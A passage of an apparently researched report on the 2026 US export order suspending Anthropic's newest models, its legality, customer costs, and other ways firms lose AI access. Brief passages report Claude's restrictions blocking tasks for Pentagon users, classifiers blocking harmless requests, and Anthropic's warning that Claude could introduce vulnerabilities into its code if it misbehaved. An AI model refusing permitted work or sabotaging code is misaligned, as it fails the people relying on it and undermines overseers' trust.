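This point has limits, however. Legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. Renting a chip also differs from using a model, because the renter gets computing power, while a customer who queries Fable 5 may get the dangerous information itself.

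If the bill became law, it would probably fix much of the legal weakness in the June order. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from a location other than the item's, when the commerce secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The Toronto recruiter's use of Fable 5 would fit this definition if the model counts as a controlled item. BIS would still have to write regulations saying which items and which users need a licence. Customers could then read the rules in advance, unless BIS also kept using private letters.

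An earlier version of the bill passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. In March 2026 the current version was waiting in the Senate banking committee. In June its House sponsor, Lawler (2026), proposed in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* to attach the whole text to a larger bill, apparently the annual defence bill. There is no public sign that it has become law.

### What Congress asked, and what Kessler answered

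On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order and asked for answers by 26 June. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), concerned the precedent more than Anthropic. They asked what evidence Commerce had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models on the market had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had sent such letters to other AI developers or planned to.

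The members asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 act's process for emerging technologies, which involves other agencies and public notice, and if not, what allowed it to skip that process.

Kessler gave a partial answer at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. He said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one. According to S&P Global, he explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. So Commerce can impose a requirement on a company by itself, but other departments then help decide whether to exempt the company.

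Kessler may well be right about letters that rest on the military-intelligence rule. But the four members had asked about the other provision Lutnick cited, the one for emerging technology, and Kessler's reported answer doesn't address it. Commerce might not need both provisions to win in court, but if it had to rely on the military-intelligence rule alone, it would be using a rule that names particular countries to justify a ban on all countries.

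Members of both parties were uneasy at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models, but said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

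He pointed to an executive order of 2 June as the current framework. It invites developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release and expressly creates no licensing requirement. When Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that developers now knew the bureau could restrict their models if they ignored the framework. Developers can still decline, but they have to consider what happened to Anthropic.

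Accepting the invitation may not help much either, since the government's testing of Fable 5 before the launch didn't spare Anthropic the letter.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

There appears to be no public ruling on whether Lutnick's order was lawful. Anthropic, the company with the most obvious reason to sue, negotiated instead. Its customer Legion did sue, arguing among other things that the order went beyond what the 2018 act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, so a judge might find that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could respond that Lutnick has reserved the right to reimpose them.

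Two courts have ruled on Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, but neither ruled on the June order. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had retaliated unlawfully when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, however, a divided appeals panel in Washington held that national-security concerns justified excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Both cases concern the Pentagon's own supply chain and don't settle whether a Canadian's use of a hosted model is an export.

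Commerce published a rule on remote access in mid-November, but it deals with chips. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Because the licence applies to shipping the hardware, which everyone agrees is an export, BIS didn't have to claim that using a chip over the internet is one. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows but doesn't entirely overturn the bureau's old position on remote access.

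The November rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. That rule had put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. Commerce now has no general rule on models, but it can still write to companies individually. In June, Mayer Brown suggested a more predictable approach, in which BIS could publish the technical thresholds that concern it, using an existing temporary category for items not yet on the list. Developers would then know before a launch whether their model was likely to need a licence.

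No other AI developer is publicly known to have received a letter like Anthropic's. This is weak evidence that none has, because BIS sends such letters in confidence and the public learned of this one only because Anthropic announced it. The government may also get what it wants without a letter. HSF Kramer reported that in late June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product for almost three weeks has a strong incentive to agree to such a request.

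Treasury's sanctions powers offer another possible route. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so treating the provision of an online service as illegal is much less novel under sanctions law. But the statute behind those powers protects "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers, and Harvard Law Review considers this route even shakier than export controls.

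The legal doubts offer customers little protection in the short run. Anthropic had a reasonable argument that the order was unlawful, but it still shut down both models the same evening because the letter threatened criminal penalties and a lawsuit takes months. Commerce did not give up its legal theory when it relented. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted approved organisations from the licence requirement for exports "including deemed exports", which implies that access had needed a licence all along. Four days later he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

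A second order might affect American and foreign customers differently. While the controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect information about citizenship and nationality, and HSF Kramer presume it did so to comply with the order. If Anthropic can sort its users by nationality next time, American companies might keep their recruiting assistants while Canadian ones lose theirs. The US government would then find such an order politically easier to issue, since far fewer American businesses would complain.

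## What did the suspension cost customers, and did they change suppliers?

The documented harm to customers is small, and there is no good evidence that the suspension made them leave Anthropic. One software company told a court that it might not survive, and some researchers lost a tool they had used for a day or two. Anthropic's revenue kept rising quickly afterwards. Meta and Microsoft did cut their use of Claude, but mainly to save money.

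Public accounts probably understate the harm, since a company that lost a week's work in June had little reason to advertise it.

### Legion LegalTech

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up in San Jose, relies on Anthropic's models for its software, which helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June, eleven days into the suspension, the company sued the US government in Washington, DC. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

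Legion argued that frontier AI moves so fast that a company that falls behind its competitors during a suspension can't catch up later. It asked the court to cancel the order and to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the government from enforcing the order during the case.

Legion's lawyers had to call the harm "irreparable" because courts generally grant a preliminary injunction only to prevent harm that money can't make good later. The description may still be true, but press accounts of the complaint don't mention any lost client or sum of money.

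It is also unclear how much Legion already depended on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said in its complaint that it had a contractual right to the model, which was "integral to building and operating its platform". But TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion was still integrating Fable 5 into its products, which is easier to believe because the model had been on sale for only three days. Both descriptions could be true if Legion's developers were using Fable 5 to write the software while its clients still relied on an older Claude model. The suspension would then have slowed Legion's development work, but its clients could have carried on drafting.

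Legion would have lost access on the same evening even if all its staff had been American, so its Canadian developers can't be the whole explanation, as TechRadar's account implies they are. The Canadians mattered more to the lawsuit. Because the order covered them, Legion could blame the government directly instead of the way Anthropic had chosen to comply. "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access", Legion said in its complaint. For the American staff, that is true only if Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from the Canadians.

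Legion's fear of losing out to competitors is the weakest part of its case. Competitors that used Claude had also lost Fable 5, and Legion could have bought access to the OpenAI models that others were still using. Legion itself argued that the ability to review code for vulnerabilities is common among frontier models, so the government had no reason to single out Anthropic's.

Legion could reply that Fable 5 might be ordinary at finding vulnerabilities and still much better than the alternatives at building legal software. It might also say that adapting a product to another company's model takes weeks. Both points are reasonable, but a company can usually survive a delay and the cost of switching.

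Legion dropped the case once the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), posted on 31 July by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said the case had been about whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion got its model back without a court ruling, and nobody found out whether a suspension of several months would have closed the company.

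### Others who lost work

Naomi Unkelos-Shpigel, a software engineering researcher at Braude College of Engineering in Israel, used Fable 5 for about a day and a half before it went offline. In Ynetnews' *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test*, she said it had advanced her research in ways that would otherwise have taken much longer, and that colleagues had reported breakthroughs on problems they had been stuck on for years. Her colleagues' breakthroughs are hard to assess, because the account is second-hand and day-old results may turn out to be wrong when checked.

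Unkelos-Shpigel complained that Fable 5 went away before the announced date of 22 June. That date was probably the end of an introductory offer. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* reports that Anthropic had planned to include the model in paid subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge subscribers extra for what they used. If so, researchers like her lost about ten days in which they could have used a powerful model at no extra charge. That is a real loss to someone in the middle of a project, but she had done her research without Fable 5 until that week and could do so again.

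The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the Anthropic models when it lost access to them, according to The Next Web. The US government justified its order on security grounds, but the order interrupted an ally's security testing of the same models. Opus 4.8 was a tolerable substitute for most users, but the institute couldn't find out how dangerous Fable 5 is by testing Opus 4.8.

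The order also made work for companies that hardly used the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to disable or reroute any software that called the suspended models, and to record when access stopped and which substitute they used. It also told them to check whether any outside supplier was still sending requests to a suspended model on their behalf. A company that used the recruiting assistant from the first section and had a few foreign recruiters might have spent more on a lawyer that week than it lost from the outage. Fortune (2026) reported on 13 June that Anthropic had apologised to customers for the disruption and said it believed the order was a misunderstanding.

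### Losing a provider or losing its newest model

Anthropic's older models kept working throughout, so these customers had lost its newest model and not their provider.

While the models were still off, the forecasting company FutureSearch judged in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) that the damage to Anthropic's business would be limited because Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing tool for programmers, ran on Opus and Sonnet models that the order did not cover. FutureSearch kept its pre-order estimate of $93 billion for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027.

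Few companies are likely to have moved important work to Fable 5 in three days, because a careful business first tests a new model on its own tasks, which usually takes longer. Anthropic also charged $50 per million output tokens (the pieces of words in which a model writes its answers), twice the price of Opus. That may be worth paying for difficult programming, but a company that only wants summaries of CVs would have had little reason to switch. On 12 June the typical recruiting assistant was almost certainly still using an older model, so its users would not have noticed the suspension.

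An order that covered every Claude model would have been far more serious. Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* cites a Ramp AI Index estimate that about 43.5% of US businesses were paying Anthropic in July. The index is based on spending by customers of Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, so the share among all US businesses may well be lower. Even so, many companies would have had to find another supplier immediately, and the June suspension gives little idea of how they would have managed.

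The timing also limited the damage. Companies build on a new model gradually, so a model they can do without in its first week may be essential six months later. If Lutnick had sent the same letter in December, it could have stopped a lot of working software. The small losses in June are therefore little reassurance about the next order, even if it also spares the older models.

### The warnings in June

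In Dunham's paraphrase, Pelosi thought enterprises "haven't fully priced in" the risk of a shutdown. A company prices in a risk by changing what it buys or how much it is willing to pay, such as by asking for a discount or paying for a second supplier.

Some observers expected this effect. Axios reported that Jim Reid, global head of macro research at Deutsche Bank, wrote at the time, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." He thought the order would hurt American technology companies if it proved more than a temporary blip. His warning mostly lapsed when the models came back, but Lutnick has the right to reimpose the controls, so customers still rely on something the government can switch off.

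Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research organisation in Washington, said that customers would now expect the government to treat future OpenAI and Google models as security risks too. He specified that he meant the risk of losing access, not that the models themselves were dangerous. He was at least partly right within weeks, when the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. He also argued that export controls always "encourage the development of alternative suppliers", and that the possibility of a cutoff gave open models a big advantage.

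This second prediction, about what customers do, is harder to confirm. Fortune (2026) suggested on 16 June that foreign customers might drift towards home-grown models, but added that Europe had no real alternative to the American ones. Riehl wrote that week that Cohere had reported "huge" interest from potential customers, but this doesn't show that any of them bought anything. According to Axios, businesses were already reluctant to commit to one AI laboratory because a competitor might release something better. The suspension gave them a second reason to avoid long contracts, so it is hard to tell which reason made a buyer cautious.

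### Anthropic's sales after the suspension

Customers as a group did not stop buying from Anthropic. Its revenue was $17 billion in the three months to 30 September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives these figures, which come from the amended prospectus for the company's stock-market listing.

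Growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. The suspension doesn't explain this well, because all but its last day fell in the second quarter, so any sales that Anthropic lost while the models were off would have lowered second-quarter growth. For the suspension to explain the slower third quarter, customers would have had to leave or hold back after Fable 5 returned.

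Part of the slowdown in percentage growth also comes from growing from a larger base. Anthropic added roughly $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue between the first and second quarters and $5.4 billion between the second and third, a much milder decline than the drop in its percentage growth rate. Hardly any company can more than double its sales every three months for long.

Lower prices explain a little more. Anthropic said that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%. Some customers may have won their discounts by complaining about the suspension, which would be a direct way of pricing in the risk. But Anthropic doesn't give that as a reason, and Nolan suggests that the pressure to lower prices came from competitors' price cuts.

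Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, offers several other explanations in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and does not include the suspension among them. He mentions problems with how Fable retains customers' data, the poor reception of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and OpenAI's impressive Astra model. He also passes on a claim that customers use less AI in the third quarter because of the season. He wrote before the amended prospectus came out and used a slightly lower revenue estimate, but the difference is too small to affect his explanations.

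Anthropic listed the suspension as a risk for investors. It warned that the government could take similar action again and that this could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. The company also wrote that it might suffer "material revenue losses" from events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. That warning is not an estimate of what the suspension cost.

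Neither warning is strong evidence that customers left. Companies routinely list such dangers before selling shares, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out, partly because investors may sue if they don't. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing them all would have little direct effect on sales. The larger danger would be commercial customers deciding that a company on bad terms with Washington is an unreliable supplier.

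Investors may have taken the risk more seriously than customers did. After the order, FutureSearch's forecaster cut the estimated chance that Anthropic would list its shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and lowered the pessimistic estimate of the company's value from $750 billion to $627 billion. The forecaster raised that value to about $720 billion once the controls were gone. These figures are one forecaster's judgement, not market prices. Despite fears of a delay, Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the date the forecaster had thought most likely in June.

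Total revenue also can't show whether customers found a second supplier. A company that kept paying Anthropic and opened an account with OpenAI in July would look the same in these figures as one that had changed nothing.

### Why Meta and Microsoft cut back

Two very large customers did reduce their use of Claude. In early October, The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude* reported that both companies were steering employees towards their own tools. The suspension was not among the reported reasons.

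Microsoft's executives had expected to spend about $1 billion this year on Anthropic's technology for internal use, but have since cut that budget by a third or slightly more. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had been directing staff to its own coding tool, GitHub Copilot, though engineers could still choose other models, Kanchwala reports. Microsoft continues to sell Claude to its cloud customers.

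Microsoft began cancelling Claude Code licences before the suspension. Fortune (2026) covered the cancellations on 22 May, three weeks before Lutnick's letter, in an article about the rising cost of AI. It also reported that Uber had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months.

At Meta, the number of employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 earlier in the year to about 30,000. *消息称Meta和微软要求员工减少使用Claude，多用自家AI节省成本* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the most detailed account of the reasons. Meta wanted to save money and promoted its own tools, MetaCode and Muse Code. It had also laid off about 10% of its staff in the spring. If Claude Code users were laid off at the same rate as other staff, the layoffs account for about 6,000 of the 30,000-user decline.

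Even after this decline, Meta spent more than $105 million on Claude Code in 28 days. That is about $3,500 per remaining user, which makes the cost motive easy to believe.

Meta had another reason to limit its engineers' use of outside tools. It feared that Claude's answers would end up in the training data for its own models. Mann's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* describes a memo telling some teams to pause certain tasks for this reason. The limits also applied to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which the June order never affected. And Meta still intended to give employees access to new models from other companies, according to a press report quoted in Parekh's *AI*, a newsletter post about Meta's spending. Meta would probably have planned to give employees less access to these models if its main worry had been suddenly losing them.

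The suspension may still have helped managers who already wanted to spend less on Claude win the argument. But nobody at either company is on record citing it as a reason, and other businesses were limiting AI use at the same time because of cost. 404 Media obtained internal messages and other material from half a dozen companies, including Adobe, which was ending employees' unlimited access to Claude. In at least one of them, AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month.

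Meta and Microsoft are also poor guides to what other customers will do, because both build AI models themselves. A hospital or an insurance company that wants to stop using Claude will usually have to buy from another provider.

### Have companies priced in the risk?

Steady sales don't show whether customers had already allowed for a shutdown. If they had, they would have learned little from the June order and carried on as before, but they would also have carried on if they had never thought about the risk and still weren't thinking about it.

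Most of Anthropic's big customers have no long-term contract and can reduce or stop their purchases at any time, IT之家 reports from the prospectus. This doesn't clearly support the first explanation, because customers may have wanted the freedom mainly so that they could move to a better or cheaper model. A flexible contract also doesn't keep a customer's software running after a shutdown, though it limits what the customer owes.

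The claim attributed to Pelosi has somewhat better evidence. Kanchwala cites a survey, reported by the Wall Street Journal in October, in which only 11% of nearly 400 businesses could accurately forecast their AI spending. A company that can't predict its ordinary bill has probably not worked out what losing the service for three weeks would cost.

Most companies may have little to lose. In July the median business in Ramp's index spent $11.95 per employee on AI, compared with $7,400 for the median business in the top 1%. This fits Pelosi's remark that companies are only scratching the surface, and it suggests that a typical business could reasonably ignore the risk for now.

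But a company can depend heavily on a service that costs it little. The recruiting assistant might write four hundred summaries a week, each about 300 words long. At the Opus price of $25 per million output tokens, they would cost around $4, plus a charge for reading the CVs. If the company has halved its recruiting team, hiring depends on those summaries. Even if Anthropic made the service free, the company would save only a few dollars a week, which couldn't make up for three weeks without the model. To protect itself, the company would have to pay for another way to get the CVs read.

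## How else can a company lose access to its AI provider?

Most companies that lose access to an AI model will lose it because of a technical fault or because the provider retires the model. Faults usually last minutes or hours, and providers usually give weeks of warning before retiring a model. The June suspension was unusual because customers had about an hour's notice and then went without the two models for almost three weeks. But a provider can suspend a single customer in much the same way without a government order, and the customer will rarely recover its losses.

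The table compares the main causes. Its contract periods come from Anthropic's standard business agreement, the *Commercial Terms of Service*, but large customers may have negotiated better ones.

| Cause | Who decides | Notice to customers | How long it lasts | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | Nobody | None | Usually minutes or hours | One model, or everything the provider sells |
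| Retirement of an old model | Provider | Usually weeks or months | For good | One model, for all customers |
| Suspension of an account | Provider | Possibly none | Until the provider lifts it | One customer |
| End of a contract without cause | Provider | 30 days | For good | One customer |
| Ban on a country or its companies | Provider | Possibly none | Indefinitely | Customers located there or with owners there |
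| Change to a running service | Provider | 30 days for prices and terms, possibly none for the model's behaviour | Until the provider reverses it | Nothing, but results, costs or data handling change |
| Export-control order | Government, then provider | About an hour in June 2026 | Almost three weeks in June 2026 | Two models, for all customers |
| Government purchasing ban | Government | Up to 180 days to comply in March 2026 | Until the government or a court lifts it | An agency's own use and its contractors' work for it |
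| Loss of a computing supplier | The supplier | 90 days to the provider in one Anthropic contract | Until the provider finds a replacement | Possibly the whole provider |

### Outages

Other companies' software reaches Claude through Anthropic's API. On its status page, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% uptime for the API over the 90 days to 26 August, or about twelve hours of downtime. For the 90 days to 10 June, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17%, or about eighteen hours of downtime. The Claude chatbot was down for slightly longer than the API in both periods. Claude for Government had the highest uptime in the later period, at 100%, perhaps because it had fewer users after the president told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models.

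Fable 5 was off for roughly 440 hours during the suspension. At the outage rates on the status page, the API would take six to nine years to accumulate that much downtime.

The 90 days to 26 August include the whole suspension, but the uptime figure clearly doesn't count it. If it did, the API's uptime would have been below 80%. This isn't dishonest, since Anthropic's other models were still answering requests. But a buyer who compares providers by uptime will learn almost nothing about the risk Pelosi described.

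Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026), an outside record based on the status page, however, shows at least one open incident for 51% of the hours in June, compared with 8% or less in every other month from April to October. The suspension notice presumably accounts for most of the difference. New incidents fell from 44 in July to nine in September, so the service seems to have become more reliable since the summer.

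Many of these incidents were small. Anthropic logged new problems on nine of the thirteen days from 12 to 24 August, often "elevated errors", meaning that more requests than usual failed but a retry might have worked. The incident on 24 August was more serious. Errors rose for almost three hours on Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and other models. In June a customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8, but during this outage Opus 4.8 was unreliable too. On 14 August, some users couldn't open the status page for about three hours because of a problem with its security certificate.

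A three-hour outage is a minor annoyance for users of the recruiting assistant, since the CVs can wait until the afternoon. Twelve hours of scattered outages would do much more harm to a company whose customer-service system answers callers in real time, and that company might reasonably worry about them more than about another export order.

### Retirement

Customers will eventually lose access to every hosted closed model, because providers replace old models with new ones and customers never have the weights. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Its Commercial Terms do not set a minimum lifetime for any model.

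Notice can be much shorter in products that people use directly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT the same day. It brought GPT-4o back for paying users after many of them complained. Companies that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API kept access throughout.

Sixty days is plenty of time to move the recruiting assistant to another model. An engineer changes the model's name in the code, runs a few hundred old CVs through the replacement and checks the summaries. But a bank that needs several internal approvals before it can use a new model may find two months very short. Companies also have to repeat this work often. Anthropic's newest Opus model was Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in June, and Opus 5 was in use by August. A company doesn't have to adopt every new version, but the one it has tested is soon old.

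Model retirement is therefore the one permanent loss that companies can plan for. Replacing retired models also helps companies prepare for other losses, since a company that has done it twice knows roughly how long an unscheduled replacement would take.

### When the provider drops a customer

Anthropic may suspend a business customer if it reasonably believes that the customer, "or any User", is breaking its rules. Users include the customer's own customers, so a company that reaches Claude through another company's software could lose access because of someone else's misuse. If two hundred employers use the same recruiting assistant and staff at one of them misuse it, Anthropic could suspend the software company's account, and the other 199 employers would lose the assistant too. The terms also let Anthropic suspend only part of a service, and it would presumably prefer to block only the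 offender. Still, the other employers have no agreement with Anthropic and may not know the risk exists.

Anthropic only has to make "reasonable efforts" to give written notice of a suspension. It can also end a contract with 30 days' notice without giving a reason, or immediately if it believes the law forbids it to serve that customer.

The best-known example of a provider limiting a customer's access involves Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given the company less than five days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to several Claude models. News reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for his company to sell Claude to OpenAI. That is an understandable commercial reason, but Windsurf's users lost a model they relied on through no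 fault of their own. They could regain some access by opening their own accounts with Anthropic.

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, and in September 2025 it began refusing companies anywhere in the world if Chinese companies owned more than half of them, directly or indirectly. An employer in Toronto could therefore lose its recruiting assistant if its shareholders sold the business to a Chinese company, even if nothing about its recruiting had changed. As Zhou (2026) points out in *The China Clause*, Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that new American rules could stop it from serving customers with links to China, and that Beijing could respond by restricting American models.

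A provider's interest in making money usually protects customers from most arbitrary decisions, but it did not help Windsurf, and Anthropic has a wider purpose than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against the responsible development of AI. It could withdraw a profitable model that it had come to consider dangerous, which would be a good reason but would still leave some customers without useful software.

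### When the model keeps running but changes

A customer can also lose access to the model it chose while still getting answers. When the classifiers block a harmless request from an engineer who pays for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead, though Anthropic notifies the engineer.

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code got worse without notice to customers. Many users complained for about a month, and Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong and that the users were largely to blame. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 April that Anthropic had since admitted its own engineering mistakes caused the decline. Some customers said they had already cancelled their subscriptions.

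A change like this can do more damage than an outage because the company may take weeks to notice it. Somebody will complain within the hour if the recruiting assistant stops working. But if it starts leaving out candidates' part-time work, uptime monitoring won't detect the problem, and the company may reject good applicants for a month before anyone compares the assistant's summaries with the CVs.

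Anthropic can change its published prices and contract terms with 30 days' notice, and can change the terms immediately if the law changes. It also limits how much customers can use. Anthropic said that when Fable 5 came back, subscribers on several plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July and had to pay extra after that. A price rise can end access for a small company with a fixed budget, just as a shutdown can, though the company has more time to react.

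A provider's data retention policy can also stop a company from using its model. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's prospectus discusses problems with Fable's data retention. If an employer has promised candidates that no outside company will keep their CVs, it can't use a model whose provider insists on storing them, even if the model runs reliably.

### The Pentagon's purchasing ban

In June the government stopped Anthropic from selling two models. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had banned the use of any Claude model in its work, including by contractors.

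The dispute began over a contract term allowing "any lawful use" of AI companies' models. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, wanted the companies to accept it, but Anthropic kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic refused the term on 26 February, Hegseth designated Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the company learned of this by email the next day. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

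The designation is based on a 2018 government purchasing law that allows an agency to refuse contracts with a supplier and to bar subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. A staffing company that recruits nurses for military hospitals may therefore have to stop using Claude for that job. It could apparently keep Claude for its civilian clients, but it would then have to run two systems, and many companies would find it easier to drop Claude altogether.

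On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the ban by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. A disagreement over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Even a customer as powerful as the Pentagon couldn't get the terms it wanted from Anthropic, so it left. The dispute is very similar to Pelosi's complaint about builders who tell the homeowner what they will and won't do.

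In mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since the dispute began, Fortune reported. That took more than three months, even though the head of the department was demanding it. The figure is the Pentagon's own and it is unclear what counts as a workflow, but the pace suggests that a large organisation can't replace a provider during a three-week suspension unless it has prepared. The Pentagon added that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider".

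The ban remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Writing on 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought they would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee a win. The August ruling in Anthropic's favour in California hasn't ended the ban either.

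### Anthropic's own suppliers

Anthropic also depends on providers, because much of the computing power it needs to run its models belongs to other companies. Its amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Some of these arrangements are easier to end than their size suggests. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, SpaceX supplies Anthropic with capacity for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. That is very little time to replace so much capacity. If SpaceX cancelled, Anthropic's customers might not lose access completely, because it has other suppliers, but they would probably face slower service and tighter usage limits.

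Anthropic's customers have already had a mild version of this. In April, Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) described surging demand that strained Anthropic's computers and led to tighter usage limits and periodic outages. The company then spent heavily on extra capacity. According to Rijo, about $5 billion of short-term computing turned a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss in the third. Incidents fell sharply over the same months. The extra computers may well have helped, though Anthropic could also have fixed its software.

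Amazon and Google also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. A business that buys Claude through Amazon relies on both Amazon and Anthropic, and either could cut it off. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reports that sales through these cloud partners made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's dependence on them hasn't fallen, though McEachran sees some progress in reducing its dependence on a few customers, and no single customer now accounts for more than 10% of revenue.

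Anthropic also tells investors about dangers that come from its own products and politics. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and could introduce vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems if it misbehaved. Anthropic also warns that its views on AI safety could provoke "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Warnings in a prospectus don't show how likely a danger is, but the political warning is more credible than most because the government had already taken two major actions against Anthropic in 2026.

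### What could a customer recover?

Anthropic's Commercial Terms allow it to suspend "any portion or all" of its services when it believes supplying them would be illegal, when they come under attack, when one of its own suppliers cuts it off, or when supplying them would become materially more expensive. It accepts no liability for the customer's losses in any of these cases. The clause predates the export order; ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* recorded the same wording on 11 May.

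An American company whose staff were all US citizens could perhaps still have argued in June that the clause didn't apply, because the government's order didn't forbid Anthropic to serve it. Anthropic could answer that it couldn't tell who was a citizen and reasonably believed that continuing would break the law. That answer seems fairly strong, and the customer would gain little by defeating it.

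Suppose the recruiting assistant was down for three weeks and the employer won this argument. The employer had paid temporary staff to read CVs and had lost business because it couldn't fill jobs. The terms rule out claims for both losses, the first as the cost of substitute services and the second as lost profits. They also limit any damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which for the recruiting assistant is a few hundred dollars.

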